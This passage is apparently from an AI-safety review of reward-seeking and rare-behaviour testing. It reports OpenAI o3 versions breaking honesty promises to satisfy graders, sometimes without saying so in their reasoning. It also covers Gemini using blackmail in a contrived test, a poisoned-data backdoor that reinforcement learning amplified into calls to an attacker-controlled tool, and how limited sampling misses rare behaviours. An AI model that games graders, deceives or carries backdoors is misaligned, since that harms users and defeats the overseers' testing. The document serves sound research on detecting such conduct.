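*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by changing what a model believes. The researchers fine-tune two copies of a model on invented documents that make opposite claims. In one set, the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and in the other, these preferences are swapped. Any difference in how the copies behave shows how strongly the model responds to the claims. The researchers use fine-tuning because a model might disbelieve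 claims placed in the prompt or recognise a test.

They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in one reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one coding task, the model can finish the work only by breaking a promise to be honest. The table gives the percentage of about 300 attempts in which it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards completing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
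|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| Late in training | 87 | 9 | 78 |

The later version already broke promises close to 87% of the time before the extra fine-tuning, so the gap does not mean that the documents taught it to do so. The main effect came from the claim that the grader rewards honesty. In the early version, both sets of documents lowered the rate, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty.

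Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as which quotation marks to use. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader against users or developers, though the strength of this trend varied between evaluations. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, the effect changed comparatively little during training. The late version had therefore become more responsive to graders in particular, not just to any claim in a document. In a separate experiment, training gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

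These results concern the conduct of a major commercial developer's model, which is rare in this field. However, Højmark and colleagues measured how sensitive the model was to its grader, not how many strategies it used, so the results do not show that o3 narrowed. They do show that a consistent record is weak evidence of how a model will behave in new circumstances. A tester who saw the late version keep 91% of its promises would badly mispredict what the same model does when it believes something different about its grader. Reading the traces would not always help. In a set of targeted tests, two o3 versions reasoned openly about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%.

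vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the experiment on public versions of Olmo 3 from before and after RLVR, and the effect did not appear. This was a course project on a different model, so it does not overturn the result for o3, but it is a sign that RLVR need not produce reward-seeking.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is only one of several motivations that training could favour about equally, and that it is far from certain that any of them will arise. If several motivations earn the same reward, the outcome depends on the starting point, the training method and chance, just as it does when several answers are equally good.

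*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) gives an extreme example. Zhong trained Qwen3.5-2B with GRPO, using rewards the model assigned to its own answers. All 60 runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, but they produced models with different personas. Some models claimed humanlike feelings, and one produced strings of hyphenated nonsense. Within a run, however, responses to different questions were largely consistent. A finished model can therefore be fairly predictable even if nobody could have predicted how its training would turn out. Zhong calls this a toy project, and a checker of correct answers would constrain training much more tightly.

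Knowing the RLVR reward isn't enough to predict all of a model's behaviour, because some habits come from SFT. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied a version of Google's Gemini that had been through SFT but not reinforcement learning. It was sometimes confused about the date, and it used blackmail in a highly contrived test. Both behaviours came largely from the model that had written its training examples. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the responses removed the behaviours, but dropping the prompts did not.

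### Behaviours that tests have not shown

Suppose a behaviour occurs in a fraction p of a model's responses. The chance of seeing none in n independent samples is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that is still compatible with seeing none, at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 320 samples, this is 0.93%, or about 9,300 cases in a million uses.

| Samples without the behaviour | Highest compatible rate | Cases in a million uses |
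|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 29,500 |
| 320 | 0.93% | 9,300 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3 |

The bound applies to a behaviour the tester chose in advance. Testers who check many behaviours and list the ones that never appeared should expect some of those to have rates above the bound. Zhou and Li tracked 379 solution families. If each family had a true rate of 0.93%, about 19 would by chance never appear in 320 attempts.

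Narrowing changes what a tester can learn from a given number of samples. Suppose training leaves a model using one method 99.6% of the time and each of four others 0.1% of the time. A tester can then describe its ordinary behaviour almost perfectly from a handful of samples, which helps anyone who needs routine work done consistently. But each of the other methods has only a 2% chance of appearing in 20 samples, even though the model would use the four about 4,000 times in total over a million runs.

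The bound also assumes that later uses resemble the test. Zhou and Li's narrowed model never entered 28 solution families in 320 attempts, but when it was given the opening of a solution from those families, it completed about half of its attempts. Suppose that a behaviour appears half the time in a particular context and never elsewhere, and that 1% of real uses provide that context. The behaviour will then occur about 5,000 times in a million uses. A test of 320 typical uses has about a 20% chance of missing it, and a test that leaves out the context will miss it regardless of sample size.

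The bound and this calculation apply to any behaviour, but the 28 families were harmless arithmetic, so they do not show that misconduct a model has stopped showing is also intact and would return in the right context. The o3 experiment partly supports that idea, because a change of belief raised the rate of broken promises from 9% to 87%. But the model was already breaking some promises at the lower rate, and the experiment did not test whether narrowing had hidden anything. A model may also not show a behaviour because it can rarely carry it out, as with many of the other unseen families that Zhou and Li tested.

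Further training can also make a rare behaviour common. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Zhang, 2026) used poisoned SFT data to teach agents to call an outside tool that an attacker controlled. After SFT, the attack succeeded 0% to 0.2% of the time. The tool gave correct answers, so calling it earned reward during ordinary reinforcement learning. This training raised the success rate to between 40% and 98% on inputs like those in training, and to between 13% and 30% on others. At a rate of 0.2%, a test of 320 samples would miss the behaviour about 53% of the time. Because this habit was planted, the result does not show how often rare misconduct arises and spreads on its own.

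Testers can learn more from a small sample if they estimate probabilities as well as counting occurrences. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses elicitation probabilities, the chance that a given prompt will produce a behaviour. It forecasts from the highest of these values, because at large scale a few unusual prompts may account for most of the risk. Wu and Hilton had earlier forecast only the probability of a specific one-token output on artificial prompts.

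Suppose the highest elicitation probability is one in ten million among 100 prompts, one in a million among 1,000 and one in 100,000 among 10,000. Sampling each of the 10,000 prompts once would probably not produce the behaviour. But if the trend continued, the highest probability among ten million prompts would be about one in 100, high enough for a user who repeated the prompt with that probability to see the behaviour fairly soon.

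Such a forecast depends on the trend continuing and on real prompts resembling the test prompts. The probability of a final action is also harder to calculate in practice for reasoning models, because a model can reach the same action through very many traces, and the action's total probability is the sum over all of them. Narrowing could also make the extrapolation less reliable. If a behaviour is extremely improbable in ordinary contexts but likely after a particular opening, its probability may jump between prompts, and a sample without that opening would not reveal the jump.
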